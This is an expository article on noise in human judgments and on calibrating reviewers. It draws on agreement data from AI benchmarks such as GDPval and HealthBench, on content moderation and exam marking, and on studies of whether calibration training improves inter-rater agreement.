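$$\frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i,j}(x_{ij}-\bar{x}_{i\cdot})^2 = \frac{1}{m}\sum_j(\bar{x}_{\cdot j}-\bar{x})^2 + \frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i,j}(x_{ij}-\bar{x}_{i\cdot}-\bar{x}_{\cdot j}+\bar{x})^2$$

where $\bar{x}_{i\cdot}$ is a case average, $\bar{x}_{\cdot j}$ a reviewer average and $\bar{x}$ the average of all the scores.

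About 86% of the noise in this firm is level noise, so its main problem is that A is harsh and C is generous. (A real audit needs many more cases. With only three, a reviewer who happened to dislike two of them would look harsh in general.)

An auditor can't separate level noise from pattern noise using a single case. If the firm had only case 1, C's score of 9 could mean that C is generous or that C particularly liked that report. The magazine strategy+business gives underwriters' different prices for a specific policy as an example of pattern noise, but some of that difference could equally be level noise.

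One round of scoring also can't separate pattern noise from occasion noise. B gave case 2 an 8, a point higher than predicted. Perhaps B values something in that report that the others don't care about. If so, B would probably score it high again next month. Or perhaps B was just in a good mood. To tell these explanations apart, the firm would have to give B the same report again once B had forgotten the first score. Without that second score, the figure for pattern noise includes an unknown amount of occasion noise.

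Noise in human labels also affects the scores of AI systems tested against those labels. *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning* examined the labels for two sets of commonsense questions and found a non-trivial amount of noise in both. The noise changed estimates of how well people and systems such as ChatGPT performed, often by statistically significant margins.

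### Three sets of figures

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is an OpenAI benchmark with tasks from 44 occupations, such as engineering and nursing. The tasks take a professional seven hours on average. An expert in the relevant occupation saw the request, the reference files and whole, unlabelled pieces of work, some by AI models and some by a human professional, and ranked them. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The published agreement figures come from a subset of 220 tasks.

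Two experts who judged the same AI output had an agreement score of 70.8% on the benchmark, which gives half credit when one expert declares a tie and the other picks a winner. If any such pairs occurred, experts gave identical verdicts less than 70.8% of the time. Two people choosing at random among "AI better", "human better" and "tie" would score about 56%.

Agreement was much higher on Google DeepMind's benchmark of professional tasks that depend on reading drawings, charts and scans. In *MKA*, Singh, Yogin and colleagues (2026) gave three experts one AI-made deliverable for each of 50 tasks. The experts, who didn't know which model had made it, gave a separate pass or fail on each criterion in the task's rubric, and any two of them agreed on 99.8% of these verdicts. About 70% of the verdicts were passes, so chance alone would have produced only 57.6% agreement.

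The researchers first kept only the criteria with a weight of at least 3 out of 5, to concentrate on matters of substance. They also removed some redundant passes from tasks with high scores, which would tend to lower raw agreement by leaving out easy verdicts. Nobody measured agreement on the low-weight criteria. The experts were probably near-unanimous mainly for the reason Singh and colleagues give, which is that the rubrics consist of objective checks. Each criterion specifies an expected value, a tolerance or a required property, and the expert checks whether the deliverable meets it.

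Content moderators fall between these two. In *Venire*, Koshy, Choi and colleagues (2024) found only two studies that had directly measured how often moderators disagree. In both, moderators of large Reddit forums reviewed users' comments. Two moderators disagreed on 23% of 222 comments in one study and 13% of 134 in the other, though *Venire*'s introduction gives 16% for the second. People wrote these comments, but moderators make a similar decision when they check a chatbot's replies against a policy.

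Disagreement was higher when the researchers compared the moderators' verdicts with what had happened to the comments on the forum, at 26% in one study and 28% in the other. Moderators in a study may read more carefully than usual, or may know less about the context than the moderator who originally handled the comment.

### How much depends on the question?

*GDPval* and *MKA* both use experienced professionals, realistic office work and the same agreement formula, yet their agreement rates differ by 29 percentage points. The most obvious difference between them is the form of the question. An expert in *GDPval* has to decide how much a wrong figure matters compared with an ugly slide, so two experts could agree on every fault in a report and still disagree about whether it was better than the human's. The models also differed on these qualities, with Claude Opus 4.1 doing especially well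 on appearance and GPT-5 on accuracy.

In *MKA*, the expert who wrote each rubric had already settled such questions by choosing the criteria and their weights. A second expert checked each task, but the 99.8% doesn't show whether two experts working separately would have written the same rubric. A comparison of independently written rubrics might have revealed some of the disagreement that *GDPval* measured among graders.

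Asking for comparisons instead of scores would not have closed the gap, because comparisons remove level noise (differences in reviewers' general severity) but not pattern noise. Sibony recommends comparisons in the McKinsey Quarterly interview because people interpret the points on a scale differently. *GDPval* already uses comparisons, so level noise can't explain much of its disagreement.

Splitting a judgment into separate pass-or-fail criteria doesn't produce near-perfect agreement either. HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark of medical answers, also has experts apply written criteria one at a time, and they disagreed on 22.5% of cases. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) had three language models classify the criteria. About 70% were classified as normative, meaning that they call for an evaluation rather than a check of fact or procedure,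 though the models agreed only moderately with one another. For example, doctors can all see whether an answer contains a certain number, but they may differ on whether it hedges enough.

| | Question | Raw agreement | Chance-corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Which piece of work is better? | 71%, with half credit for ties | not reported |
| Moderators, 222 comments | Does this comment break the rules? | 77% | 0.46 |
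| HealthBench | Does the answer meet this criterion? | about 78% | about 0.4, calculated from the published rates |
| Moderators, 134 comments | Does this comment break the rules? | 87% | not reported |
| MKA | Does the file contain this value or feature? | 99.8% | 0.996 |

None of these studies varied the question while holding the material constant, so the table can't show how much of the gap is due to the question. The best evidence on that is the hate-speech experiment by Röttger and colleagues, in which detailed guidelines raised agreement by about 20 points. The question plausibly explains most of the gap between *GDPval* and *MKA*, but the tasks, experts and AI models also differed.

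Agreement also depends on which outputs the experts review. Patwardhan and colleagues found that experts agreed most about the weaker models, whose work was easier to tell apart from a professional's and less likely to beat it. A team reviewing a poor AI system may therefore agree less once the system improves, even if the reviewers don't change.

### What doctors disagreed about in HealthBench

The HealthBench data are large enough to look for causes of disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians. The verdicts covered 29,511 cases, each consisting of one AI answer judged against one of 34 criteria. The physicians gave a passing verdict 77% of the time. Exactly two physicians graded 94.1% of cases, so nearly all disputes were between two physicians, with no majority.

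In their statistical model, the identity of the physician accounted for 2.4% of the variance in pass/fail verdicts, the criterion for 15.8%, and the residual (everything else) for 81.8%.

The physicians were therefore about equally strict overall. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of the seven most unusual physicians, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points. The criterion had more effect on whether an answer passed, since some criteria are harder to meet than others, but it explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed.

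Borgohain and Mariathas treat their study as a noise audit. They equate the 2.4% with level noise and the 81.8% residual with pattern noise and occasion noise together. The second claim is mistaken, because their model has terms for the physician and the criterion but none for the case. If every physician recognises that one answer is good and another is bad, their verdicts will differ between the two answers. Without a case term, that variation ends up in the residual, although it is what reviewers are supposed to detect.

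In the worked example, the nine scores have a total variance of 3.78, made up of 2.67 of level noise, 0.44 of pattern noise and 0.67 of differences between the case averages. A model with a term for the reviewer but none for the case would leave a residual of 1.11, the sum of the last two. An auditor who treated that whole residual as pattern noise would overstate pattern noise by a factor of 2.5.

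The published figures for HealthBench allow a rough check of whether the whole residual is noise. If a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, the noise variance is half the rate at which two physicians disagree about the same case. If the whole residual were noise, the noise variance, including the physicians' level noise, would be 0.152, and two physicians would disagree about 30% of the time. They actually disagreed about 22% of the time, which implies a noise variance of about 0.11.

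Noise makes up roughly 60% of the variance in the verdicts. This is well below the 84% that the paper's interpretation implies, because more than a quarter of the residual variance comes from differences between answers that the physicians agreed on.

Clinicians agreed about equally well in HealthBench and in another study of medical AI, which reported an ICC of 0.43 between clinicians. Borgohain and Mariathas describe that ICC as substantially higher than their own 2.4%, but the two figures aren't comparable. This kind of ICC is the share of variance due to the cases, while the 2.4% is the share due to the physicians. The HealthBench equivalent of the ICC is the roughly 40% of variance that isn't noise.

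No physician graded the same case twice, so it is unknown how much of the noise is occasion noise. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest it could be 20% to 40% of the residual. They base this on a study of breast biopsies in which pathologists who re-examined slides with atypia, a borderline diagnosis, repeated their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time. Biopsy slides are very different from chatbot answers, so their estimate is little more than a guess.

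### Borderline answers and missing information

Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians disagreed most about answers of middling quality, measured by the share of passes, and less about very good or very bad ones. Physicians disagreed on only 1.9% of cases where the pass rate was above 94%, compared with 38.5% where it was below half.

Some of this is arithmetic, because a case that splits two physicians has a 50% pass rate by definition, which puts disputed cases in the middle of the range. The relationship remained in a version of the analysis designed to reduce this circularity, but it accounted for only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. The group below half also includes both hopeless and borderline answers, so we can't tell from the 38.5% whether physicians agree about the hopeless ones.

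Evidence beyond HealthBench also supports the idea that experts split over borderline cases. In a study that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, pathologists reading breast biopsies reached 75.3% concordance overall but 48% on atypia. The higher agreement that *GDPval* reports on weak models is also consistent with this idea.

Missing information was the other clear influence on disagreement. A separate group of physicians had sorted some of the HealthBench prompts by the kind of uncertainty in them, which allowed a comparison of 8,526 cases.

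| Uncertainty in the prompt | Cases | Disputed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only uncertainty that medicine itself can't resolve | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Some that more information would resolve | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Missing context or ambiguous wording multiplied the odds of disagreement (the disputed share divided by the undisputed share) by 2.55. True medical uncertainty made no detectable difference. Perhaps doctors can agree that an answer should admit what medicine doesn't know, but make different assumptions when a patient leaves out their age or their other medicines.

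A second set of labels shows the same pattern. Where physicians had marked a prompt as giving too little context, 35.3% of cases were disputed, compared with 25.8% where the context was sufficient. These were different prompts, however, and those that lack details may be harder to grade for other reasons. Nobody added the missing details to the same prompts and had physicians grade the answers again. The uncertainty categories also explained only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement, so most disputes would probably remain even if every prompt were complete.

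Borgohain and Mariathas tried several other explanations with little success. Disagreement varied slightly between medical specialties, but no pair of specialties differed reliably. Physicians seemed to disagree just as much when they graded answers in their own field, but this test was weak because the researchers had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had graded. Criteria with more evaluative language led to slightly more disagreement.

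They also tried to predict which cases physicians would dispute, and scored the predictions by how often a disputed case ranked above an undisputed one, where guessing gives 0.5. Predictions based on simple features such as answer length scored 0.58. Those based on a numerical representation of the full text did no better than guessing, at 0.485. By comparison, researchers working with eye scans for diabetic retinopathy have reached 0.78, perhaps because difficulty is easier to detect in an image than in a medical conversation.

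### When it matters who is reviewing

A study of political tweets suggests that it matters who does the reviewing, even though a physician's identity accounts for only 2.4% of the variance. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*, Pastor and Oostdijk (2026) had five annotators decide whether each tweet left out a premise, a conclusion or neither. An argument with an unstated premise or conclusion is called an enthymeme. For example, someone who refuses a Covid vaccine "because one day I want to have babies" leaves out the premise that vaccines cause infertility.

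All five annotators attended the same two-hour introduction to argumentation theory, went through the guidelines together, and got expert feedback on a training batch they had labelled. Three of the five then labelled each batch of about 185 tweets, and how much they agreed depended heavily on which three were labelling.

| Annotators | Krippendorff's alpha in each batch |
|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0.75, 0.69 |
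| 2, 3 and 4 | 0.54, 0.38, 0.32 |
| 3, 4 and 5 | 0.28, 0.22 |

Pastor and Oostdijk attribute the differences mainly to the make-up of the teams. The batches alone don't prove this, because each contained different tweets and the teams depended on who had time to do the work. Agreement between annotators 2, 3 and 4 ranged from 0.32 to 0.54 even though the team stayed the same, so something else also affected agreement. It may have been the tweets, or tiredness, since annotators reported that their work got noticeably worse after two hours in a day.

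All five annotators labelled a further 186 tweets. This is better evidence because differences in agreement between pairs can't be due to some pairs having easier or harder tweets. Annotators 1, 2 and 3 again agreed well with one another, with pairwise kappas of up to 0.80, while annotators 4 and 5 agreed less with the rest.

This is compatible with the HealthBench result, because the 2.4% measures only level noise and the analysis didn't test whether some pairs of physicians agreed better than others. The physician might also matter more than the 2.4% suggests. When Borgohain and Mariathas allowed physicians to differ in how strictly they applied particular criteria, the share of variance attributed to the criterion itself fell by half.

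Group size also affects measured agreement. A few physicians with unusual views barely change the overall figures in a group of 186, but replacing one reviewer in a team of three changes two of the three reviewer pairs.

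## How is a calibration session run?

Before a calibration session, a careful organisation chooses the cases to use. Afterwards, it tests the reviewers on new cases and keeps checking their judgments once they start work. Exam boards call the whole process standardisation.

AlphaPlus' *Standardisation methods, mark schemes, and their impact on marking reliability* (2014), a review of research on exam marking, found no strong or coherent evidence about which features of training make marking more accurate. The reasons for each step in a calibration session therefore come mostly from practical experience and common sense.

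### Choosing the cases

The firm that reviews AI-written market reports might choose a dozen of them. Some should be ordinary, to show whether the reviewers share a basic standard. Some should deserve scores close to the cut-off of 65, to show whether reviewers would make the same decision when a few points matter. Others should contain known traps, such as a polished report that cites a nonexistent source, to show who checks the sources. The firm would learn very little from easy cases alone because everyone would agree on them, and reviewers who saw only difficult cases might become too suspicious of ordinary work.

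For Ontario's school tests, which AlphaPlus describes in detail, staff first go through students' answers to find examples of every score. They then teach the scale using typical answers and avoid borderline ones. Typical answers show clearly what a 3 looks like, but not where a 3 ends and a 4 begins.

Organisers can choose better borderline cases if they know which distinctions reviewers find difficult. In *RuleSafe-VL*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts break content-moderation policies into separate rules to test how well AI models apply them. Their pilot cases covered the distinctions most likely to confuse the experts, such as the difference between a rule about the setting in which an image appears and a rule about the purpose of posting it.

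Reviewers can only discuss problems that come up in the cases they score. In *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents*, the three reviewers calibrated on five conversations with a voice assistant. They then scored 209 sessions, which covered 13 combinations of accent and conditions and included clips with six kinds of deliberately added audio fault. Most of these combinations and faults can't have come up in the five calibration conversations.

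*Online standardisation*, a study by Morin, Holmes and Black for England's exam regulator Ofqual, reports that senior examiners typically have only one or two days to select the practice answers, agree the marks and write any explanations.

### Scoring alone, with the evidence first

Each reviewer then scores every case alone, as in a noise audit. Morin and colleagues cite studies in which team leaders checked examiners' work with the examiners' marks in view. These studies found smaller differences than comparisons with marks set beforehand did, perhaps because seeing the examiners' marks influenced the team leaders. For the same reason, a firm that also uses an AI grader should hide the grader's scores from reviewers, as the researchers did in the voice-assistant study.

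It also helps if reviewers write down their evidence before choosing a verdict. Lu and colleagues used a worksheet on which reviewers recorded what they could see in the image and text, then which rules applied, and then whether the policy settled the case. Without such notes, a reviewer who gave a low score days earlier may have to invent a reason for it at the meeting.

### Finding the disagreement

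Before the meeting, the moderator breaks the scores down by criterion. Suppose the three analysts' scores of 52, 64 and 70 for the market report came from four criteria worth 25 points each.

| Criterion | A | B | C | Highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of figures | 18 | 19 | 18 | 1 |
| Quality of sources | 5 | 14 | 21 | 16 |
| Reasoning | 14 | 15 | 15 | 1 |
| Clarity | 15 | 16 | 16 | 1 |
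| Total | 52 | 64 | 70 | 18 |

The breakdown shows that A and C agree about nearly everything except the sources, although the totals alone make A look harsh and C generous. If the moderator told A to be more lenient overall, A might start to disagree with the others on the remaining three criteria too.

A breakdown by score can locate a fault even more precisely. In *GANDR*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a system that writes legal answers, using an AI judge to score each answer's correctness from 1 to 5. To check the judge, two people with legal training scored 120 of the answers without seeing the judge's scores. They agreed almost perfectly with each other (a weighted kappa of 0.979) and well with the judge (0.845).

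| AI judge's score | Answers | First annotator gave the same score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 86% |
| 2 | 6 | 50% |
| 3 | 6 | 50% |
| 4 | 9 | 0% |
| 5 | 49 | 92% |

Both annotators gave a 5 to all nine answers that the judge scored 4. These nine answers account for about a third of the first annotator's disagreements with the judge. A kappa of 0.845 doesn't reveal this pattern.

The likely cause is the rubric's wording. An answer with the right conclusion gets a 5 if its reasoning is sound and its citations are correct, and a 4 if it has "minor reasoning gaps or one weak citation". A strict reader and a relaxed reader could both follow the rubric and still disagree about whether a citation is weak. The breakdown can't show which reader is right, and nine answers are a small sample. The next step would be to read those nine together and write down what counts as a minor gap.

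The disagreement between 4s and 5s may not be urgent to resolve, though, because answers pass with either score. When Qian and colleagues merged the two scores, exact agreement with the judge rose from about 78% to 86%.

If the verdicts are categories, the moderator can tabulate one reviewer's labels against another's. Lu and colleagues did this for two experts, whose agreement had a kappa of 0.75 for types of rule and 0.76 for how the rules interact. Most of their disagreements about types of rule were over the distinction between setting and purpose, even though the pilot cases had covered it.

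### Discussing the widest gaps

The meeting should start with the reports whose scores differ most, in case time runs out. For each report, the moderator asks each reviewer what they saw in it before anyone mentions a score, because people who have announced a number tend to defend it.

In the example, A might explain that the report takes its market size from a trade association's press release, which A doesn't consider a proper source. C counted five named sources and didn't mind who wrote them. Both read the report carefully, but the criterion "quality of sources" doesn't specify whether a source must be independent. If C had overlooked the press release, the rubric wouldn't need to change.

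The group then amends the rubric or records its interpretation, using the disputed report as an example. The voice-assistant reviewers left the rubric's descriptions of each score unchanged and kept only informal notes on what they agreed. A reviewer who joined later would have had little guidance, and the original three had to rely largely on memory through 209 sessions.

The meeting seems to have left some ambiguities unresolved. One dimension was how well the assistant adapted its speaking rate. In the short form of the rubric, an assistant gets a 5 if it "perfectly matches caller's pace" and a 3 if it keeps to a fixed pace that is acceptable. An assistant whose fixed pace happens to suit the caller fits both descriptions. The researchers concluded that people still interpreted this dimension and another, overall fidelity, differently, and they recommended rewriting both.

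The group doesn't have to agree on every case, and Lu and colleagues explicitly did not want calibration to force agreement on ambiguous ones. Their experts decided when to call a case "underdetermined", meaning that missing context could change the outcome. Without that option, reviewers would have to guess the context and might learn to make the same guesses.

Changing a rubric also creates extra work. Some English examiners practise with a provisional mark scheme, which senior examiners may later revise. One maths examiner told Morin and colleagues that she then had to "unlearn" the first version. If the firm amends its rubric, it should rescore any reports its analysts reviewed under the old wording.

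### Who settles the standard?

In a consensus design, the group sets the standard. AlphaPlus describes a national survey of schoolchildren's performance in New Zealand, in which groups of up to 20 teachers watched videos of children doing tasks and discussed the scores until they felt they had reached consensus. Setting the standard together gives reviewers a sense of ownership, and they may notice kinds of answer that the rubric doesn't cover. But the group may settle on a standard that is too lenient, or follow its most confident member, and two groups may settle on different standards.

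In a hierarchical design, a lead reviewer sets the reference marks and explains them. In English exams, for example, a principal examiner's standard passes down through team leaders to the ordinary examiners. This allows a very large team to use one standard, but it also passes down any mistake the principal examiner makes.

Most of these examiners now do their standardisation online. In the practice phase, they usually mark five to ten answers to each question, and can then often see the reference marks, notes on the answers and a written explanation of each mark. The explanation matters because an examiner can give the right mark for the wrong reason and then mismark the next answer. But when Morin and colleagues watched examiners at work, some opened the explanation only if their own mark differed from the reference mark.

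Many examiners get less help than this design assumes. Morin and colleagues also surveyed 12,681 examiners, of whom 17% said they saw no written explanations in the practice phase and 44% said they got no personal feedback after it. Examiners chose whether to respond, so these shares may not apply to all examiners. Some marking systems show the reference marks only after the examiner has finished a whole exam paper, so an examiner who marks one question at a time can repeat the same mistake on every practice answer before finding out.

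Frame-of-reference training also uses reference marks from experts, but focuses on teaching reviewers what each point on the scale means. The psychologists Bernardin and Buckley proposed it in 1981 as an alternative to training that taught people to avoid common rating errors and had produced inconsistent results.

A session can take as little as 45 minutes. In a version for people who assess managers, the trainer reads out the definition of each dimension, such as decisiveness or leadership, and describes behaviour at different levels of performance. The trainees then watch a video of a manager who does well on some dimensions and badly on others, and score each dimension. Their scores go up on a whiteboard for the group to discuss. Finally, the trainer explains what score the manager should have received on each dimension, and why. Using a mixed performance helps because trainees who base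 every score on a general impression will get some of them clearly wrong.

AlphaPlus reproduces a longer outline from the US Center for Educator Compensation Reform for training people who observe teachers. Trainees first discuss their own beliefs about good teaching so that they can put them aside. Next they practise recording what they observe, and then scoring it. This addresses a problem with experienced reviewers, who often arrive with firm standards of their own.

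An organisation can combine the designs. Sinz, Banerjee and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability of simulation-based assessment for practicing physicians*, needed raters for videos of anaesthesiologists handling simulated emergencies. A panel first agreed on ratings for 24 example videos. Nine other anaesthesiologists then took a two-day course in applying the panel's standard, followed by one-to-one mentoring in person and by video call.

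### Testing reviewers on fresh cases

Reviewers who have just spent an hour discussing six reports will probably agree about those six. The firm has to give them new reports to score separately to find out whether they will agree about those too. Lu and colleagues exclude calibration cases from their published agreement figures because including them could overstate agreement.

In English exams, this test is the qualification phase. Examiners mark a further set of answers, and can start real marking only if their marks are close enough to the reference marks. However, one examiner told Morin and colleagues that people who fail may get the same answers back, and can pass by correcting them in line with the team leader's feedback. An examiner could pass this way without being able to apply the feedback to other answers.

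The voice-assistant reviewers went straight from their meeting to the main batch. One reviewer's scores for speech clarity averaged 3.74 out of 5 and another's averaged 4.85, with a similar gap for audio clarity. Scoring a round of fresh cases first might have revealed these gaps in time for another meeting.

Organisations set very different requirements for admitting reviewers.

| Reviewers | Requirement |
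|---|---|
| Scorers for the US National Assessment of Educational Progress | At least 70% agreement with expert scores |
| Scorers for Ontario's school tests | At least 70% exact matches on 14 to 20 answers |
| Supervisors for Ontario's school tests | At least 80% exact matches, with every score within one point |
| Anaesthesiology raters | Exact matches on critical parts of the performance, behaviour scores within one point on a nine-point scale, and overall ratings in the same broad band |

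The US programme's 70% threshold is more demanding than Ontario's because the programme tests its scorers on questions that are particularly hard to score, while Ontario uses solid examples of each score.

A short test will also admit some weak reviewers. Suppose a scorer would match the experts on 60% of answers in the long run. The chance that this scorer gets at least 14 out of 20 right, and so reaches Ontario's threshold, is

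$$\sum_{k=14}^{20}\binom{20}{k}\,0.6^k\,0.4^{20-k} \approx 0.25$$

Ontario allows a second attempt and dismisses scorers who fail again. If further training makes no difference, the second attempt raises this scorer's overall chance of admission to 44%. A scorer with a long-run rate of 80% has a 91% chance of passing the first time. A longer test would distinguish better between the two scorers, but would take longer to prepare and score.

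Feedback after a failed test can also make reviewers overcorrect. AlphaPlus summarises a 2002 study by Shaw in which examiners went through several rounds of training. Some who had been too harsh in the fourth round seem to have overcompensated and become too lenient in the fifth. Reviewers who have just received feedback should therefore score another fresh set before they start work.

Sinz and colleagues assessed their trainees regularly during the mentoring, and seven of the nine eventually met the requirements. Even then, two of the raters differed when they independently rated how eight doctors handled the same emergency. Their average scores for technical performance were 4.5 and 2.6 out of 9. The requirements allowed some of this difference, because an overall rating only had to be in the same band as the panel's, and the "poor" band, for example, runs from 1 to 3.

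### Hidden check cases

Reviewers who pass the test may still get careless or gradually change their standards. To detect this, an organisation can hide cases that already have a reference mark among the ordinary work.

English exam boards call these cases seeds. *Marking consistency metrics* (Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira, 2016) reports that seeds typically make up about 5% of the answers an examiner marks. The examiner generally doesn't know when a seed will appear, and marks it without seeing the reference mark. Examiners who could recognise seeds might mark them more carefully than other answers, so the board wouldn't be measuring their usual work. If the examiner's mark differs from the reference mark by more than a set tolerance, the examiner may receive guidance, be retrained or have to stop marking.

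Hidden check cases reveal problems slowly. If 5% of the firm's reports are check cases, an analyst who reviews 200 reports will see about ten of them. An analyst who misjudges one report in five still has an 11% chance of getting all ten right (0.8 to the tenth power).

Easy check cases, or seeds, are even slower to reveal inaccurate marking. In physics, where most questions are fairly objective and carry few marks, about 95% of the 2.2 million marks that examiners gave to seeds in 2015 matched the reference mark exactly. Rhead and colleagues warn that a seed with 100% agreement may just be a blank answer, which anyone can mark correctly. Seeds on which examiners often miss the reference mark can be more useful, because they may expose problems with marking. But if most examiners miss it, a senior examiner should check whether the reference mark is right.

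*Which is better one experienced marker or many inexperienced markers* points out that this kind of monitoring depends on the implicit assumption that the principal examiner's marks are correct. If those marks are too lenient, the system will flag examiners who mark accurately and approve those who are equally lenient. The error may also be hard to trace, because exam boards keep no formal record of exactly who set the reference mark for each seed.

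## Does calibration make reviewers agree more, and does it last?

Reviewers usually agree more after calibration, but the biggest gains were reported in small studies without a control group, and randomised trials have had mixed results. Training seems better at making each reviewer self-consistent than at making all reviewers equally strict. Evidence on how long the benefits last is scarce and partly contradictory.

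### Large gains in small studies

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, studied why language models make mistakes, using a tool that traces a wrong answer back to the parts of the input that produced it. Two annotators separately categorized each failure by how well the tool explained it. They agreed on 47.4% of 19 failures from EvalPlus, a set of programming problems. After they discussed what the categories meant and settled the ambiguities, they agreed on 88.2% of 34 EvalPlus failures.

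Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large, even with so few cases. But it could explain the gain on the annotators' other task, sorting the failures by type, where they agreed on 7 of 12 cases before the discussion and 20 of 24 after it.

A study of doctors who assess how well trainee doctors teach found an even sharper rise. In *Development and validity evidence for the resident-led large group teaching assessment instrument*, Frey-Vogel, Dzara and colleagues (2024) gave six paediatricians a three-hour workshop in frame-of-reference training. According to the results table, the intraclass correlation between the paediatricians' scores and those agreed on by three of the instrument's developers rose from 0.04 to 0.64. The abstract reports these figures as inter-rater reliability, but they show only indirectly how well the six agreed with one another. The training used only three videos,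 all staged, and there was no untrained group.

The trained raters then scored 48 real teaching sessions, with two raters for each. The paper attributes 2.1% of the variance in these scores to the raters, but this leaves out two terms in its table that also involve raters. Including them raises the share to 11.6%, four times the 2.9% that came from lasting differences between the trainees. So even after the raters were trained, a trainee's score depended partly on who rated the session.

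### How a study can exaggerate the gain

The simplest way to inflate a gain in agreement is to test reviewers on the cases they have just discussed. Suppose two analysts each pass or fail the same 20 market reports and disagree on eight, so they agree on 60%. They then meet and settle all eight. If they score the same reports again, remember six of those decisions and still disagree on the other two, they will agree on 18, or 90%, even if they learned nothing that applies to other reports.

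*Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (2026) measured improvement in this way. Seven annotators coded AI responses to ten conversational turns, attended a workshop to resolve their disagreements, and then coded the same turns again. Tan and colleagues' result is less open to this objection because their first round had only 19 EvalPlus cases, so at least 15 of the 34 in the second must have been new.

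New cases cause a different problem if they are easier, because agreement can then rise even if the analysts' judgment hasn't changed. If the analysts agree on 90% of clear reports and 50% of borderline ones, they will agree on 70% of a batch that is half borderline and 82% of a batch that is one-fifth borderline. In *Identifying Explanation Needs* (2025), two researchers labelled survey answers in four rounds. Their agreement was "substantial" in the first two rounds, "moderate" in the third and "almost perfect" in the fourth. The paper attributes the dip to a question that invited more open-ended answers. If the researchers had held a calibration session just before the fourth round, it would have seemed very effective.

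If a firm holds sessions when agreement is low, agreement may rise afterwards by chance. Suppose the analysts agree on 70% of reports in the long run, and the firm holds a session whenever they agree on 12 or fewer out of 20. Chance alone will trigger a session after about 23% of batches, and agreement in those batches will average 56%. The next batch will average 70% even if the session did nothing. This effect may have added a little to Tan and colleagues' main result, because they measured agreement again only on EvalPlus, where it had started lowest.

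Sometimes the reviewers change between rounds. In *DementiaBank-Emotion*, Jeong, Liao and colleagues (2026) had teams label the emotions in recordings of people with Alzheimer's disease describing a picture. After a first batch with a Fleiss's kappa of only 0.094, workshop participants agreed to judge emotion by the speaker's tone rather than by charged words, such as "robbing" a cookie jar. Kappa rose to 0.313 in the second batch and fell to 0.231 in the third.

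The workshop may well have helped, but we can't tell from these figures by how much. The benefit appears to have partly worn off, though the annotators also changed between batches. Clinical experts labelled the first batch, a business professor joined for the second, and a technical team did the third. Another group labelled recordings of healthy speakers without a workshop of their own, and reached 0.254 after the researchers excluded one annotator whose labels differed from the rest. That group isn't a proper control either, because two of its members had experience from the earlier batches.

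The rubric can also change. In *Interrater reliability of motor severity scales for hemifacial spasm* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2023), six clinicians used five scales to rate videos of 45 patients whose facial muscles contracted involuntarily. They then simplified the wording of four of the scales and practised together on five other patients. About five months after the first round, they rated the original 45 again.

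| Scale | ICC before | ICC after | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jankovic | 0.41 | 0.63 | simplified |
| Hemifacial Spasm Grading Scale | 0.43 | 0.60 | simplified, zero score added |
| Lee's | 0.47 | 0.59 | simplified, zero score added |
| Chen's | 0.43 | 0.53 | simplified |
| Tunc's | 0.65 | 0.71 | unchanged |

Agreement rose least on the scale whose wording stayed the same. That scale also had the least room to improve, but rewording the others may have helped more than the discussion did. That would be good news for an organisation, since a clearer rubric also helps reviewers who missed the meeting.

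Lee and colleagues concluded that training hadn't significantly improved any scale, because the 95% confidence intervals from the two rounds overlapped. They suggested that future studies could skip the training. This is too pessimistic, because two estimates can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap. A suitable test would also take into account that the same clinicians rated the same patients twice. All five scales moved in the same direction.

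### Tests on cases nobody had discussed

Several AI projects have checked whether reviewers agree on new material. In *FACTPICO* (Joseph, Chen and colleagues, 2024), two senior medical students scored how accurately AI-written summaries of medical trials described the patients, the treatment, the comparison treatment and the outcomes measured. They discussed their scores for the first 60 summaries, then scored another 15 without discussion. On those 15, kappa ranged from 0.56 for the patients to 0.80 for the treatment, corresponding to raw agreement of about 67% and 85%.

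These figures show that the students could agree without conferring, but they don't show an improvement because there is no figure from before the discussions. The students also used a similar four-point scale to score whether each summary reported the trial's findings correctly, but they never discussed those scores. Their kappa on that question was 0.47, lower than on any of the four questions they had discussed. This is consistent with discussion having helped, but findings may simply be harder to judge than a description of the patients.

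*Dual-Axis Policy Entailment* (2026) trained two new coders to classify pairs of policy texts, using a guide and 90 worked examples, each with the correct label and a written reason. It then tested them on 30 other pairs, a set deliberately filled with borderline cases. The new coders agreed with each other (kappa 0.519) about as well as the original coders, who had worked on the project from the start.

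Measuring agreement over several rounds is more informative than a single before-and-after comparison. For *You Never Know a Person, You Only Know Their Defenses* (2025), two annotators classified the psychological defence mechanisms of people seeking emotional support. They labelled ten new dialogues in each of four rounds, and met after each round to review disagreements and update the codebook. Kappa went from 0.496 to 0.426, then to 0.642 and 0.667. If they had stopped after two rounds, calibration would have seemed to reduce agreement. Kappa was 0.639 on the full set of 200 dialogues, so most of the gain lasted beyond the calibration rounds. The results don't separate the effect of the meetings from the effects of practice and the updated codebook.

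### Trials with a control group

A control group helps separate the effect of training from the effect of practice, since both groups get the same amount of practice. In *Grant Peer Review*, Sattler, McKnight and colleagues (2015) randomly assigned 75 professors of public health to watch an 11-minute training video or no video. The video explained the nine-point scale the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) uses for grant proposals and gave examples with the correct scores. Both groups then scored four one-sentence descriptions of proposals, such as one that is "strong but has numerous minor weaknesses".

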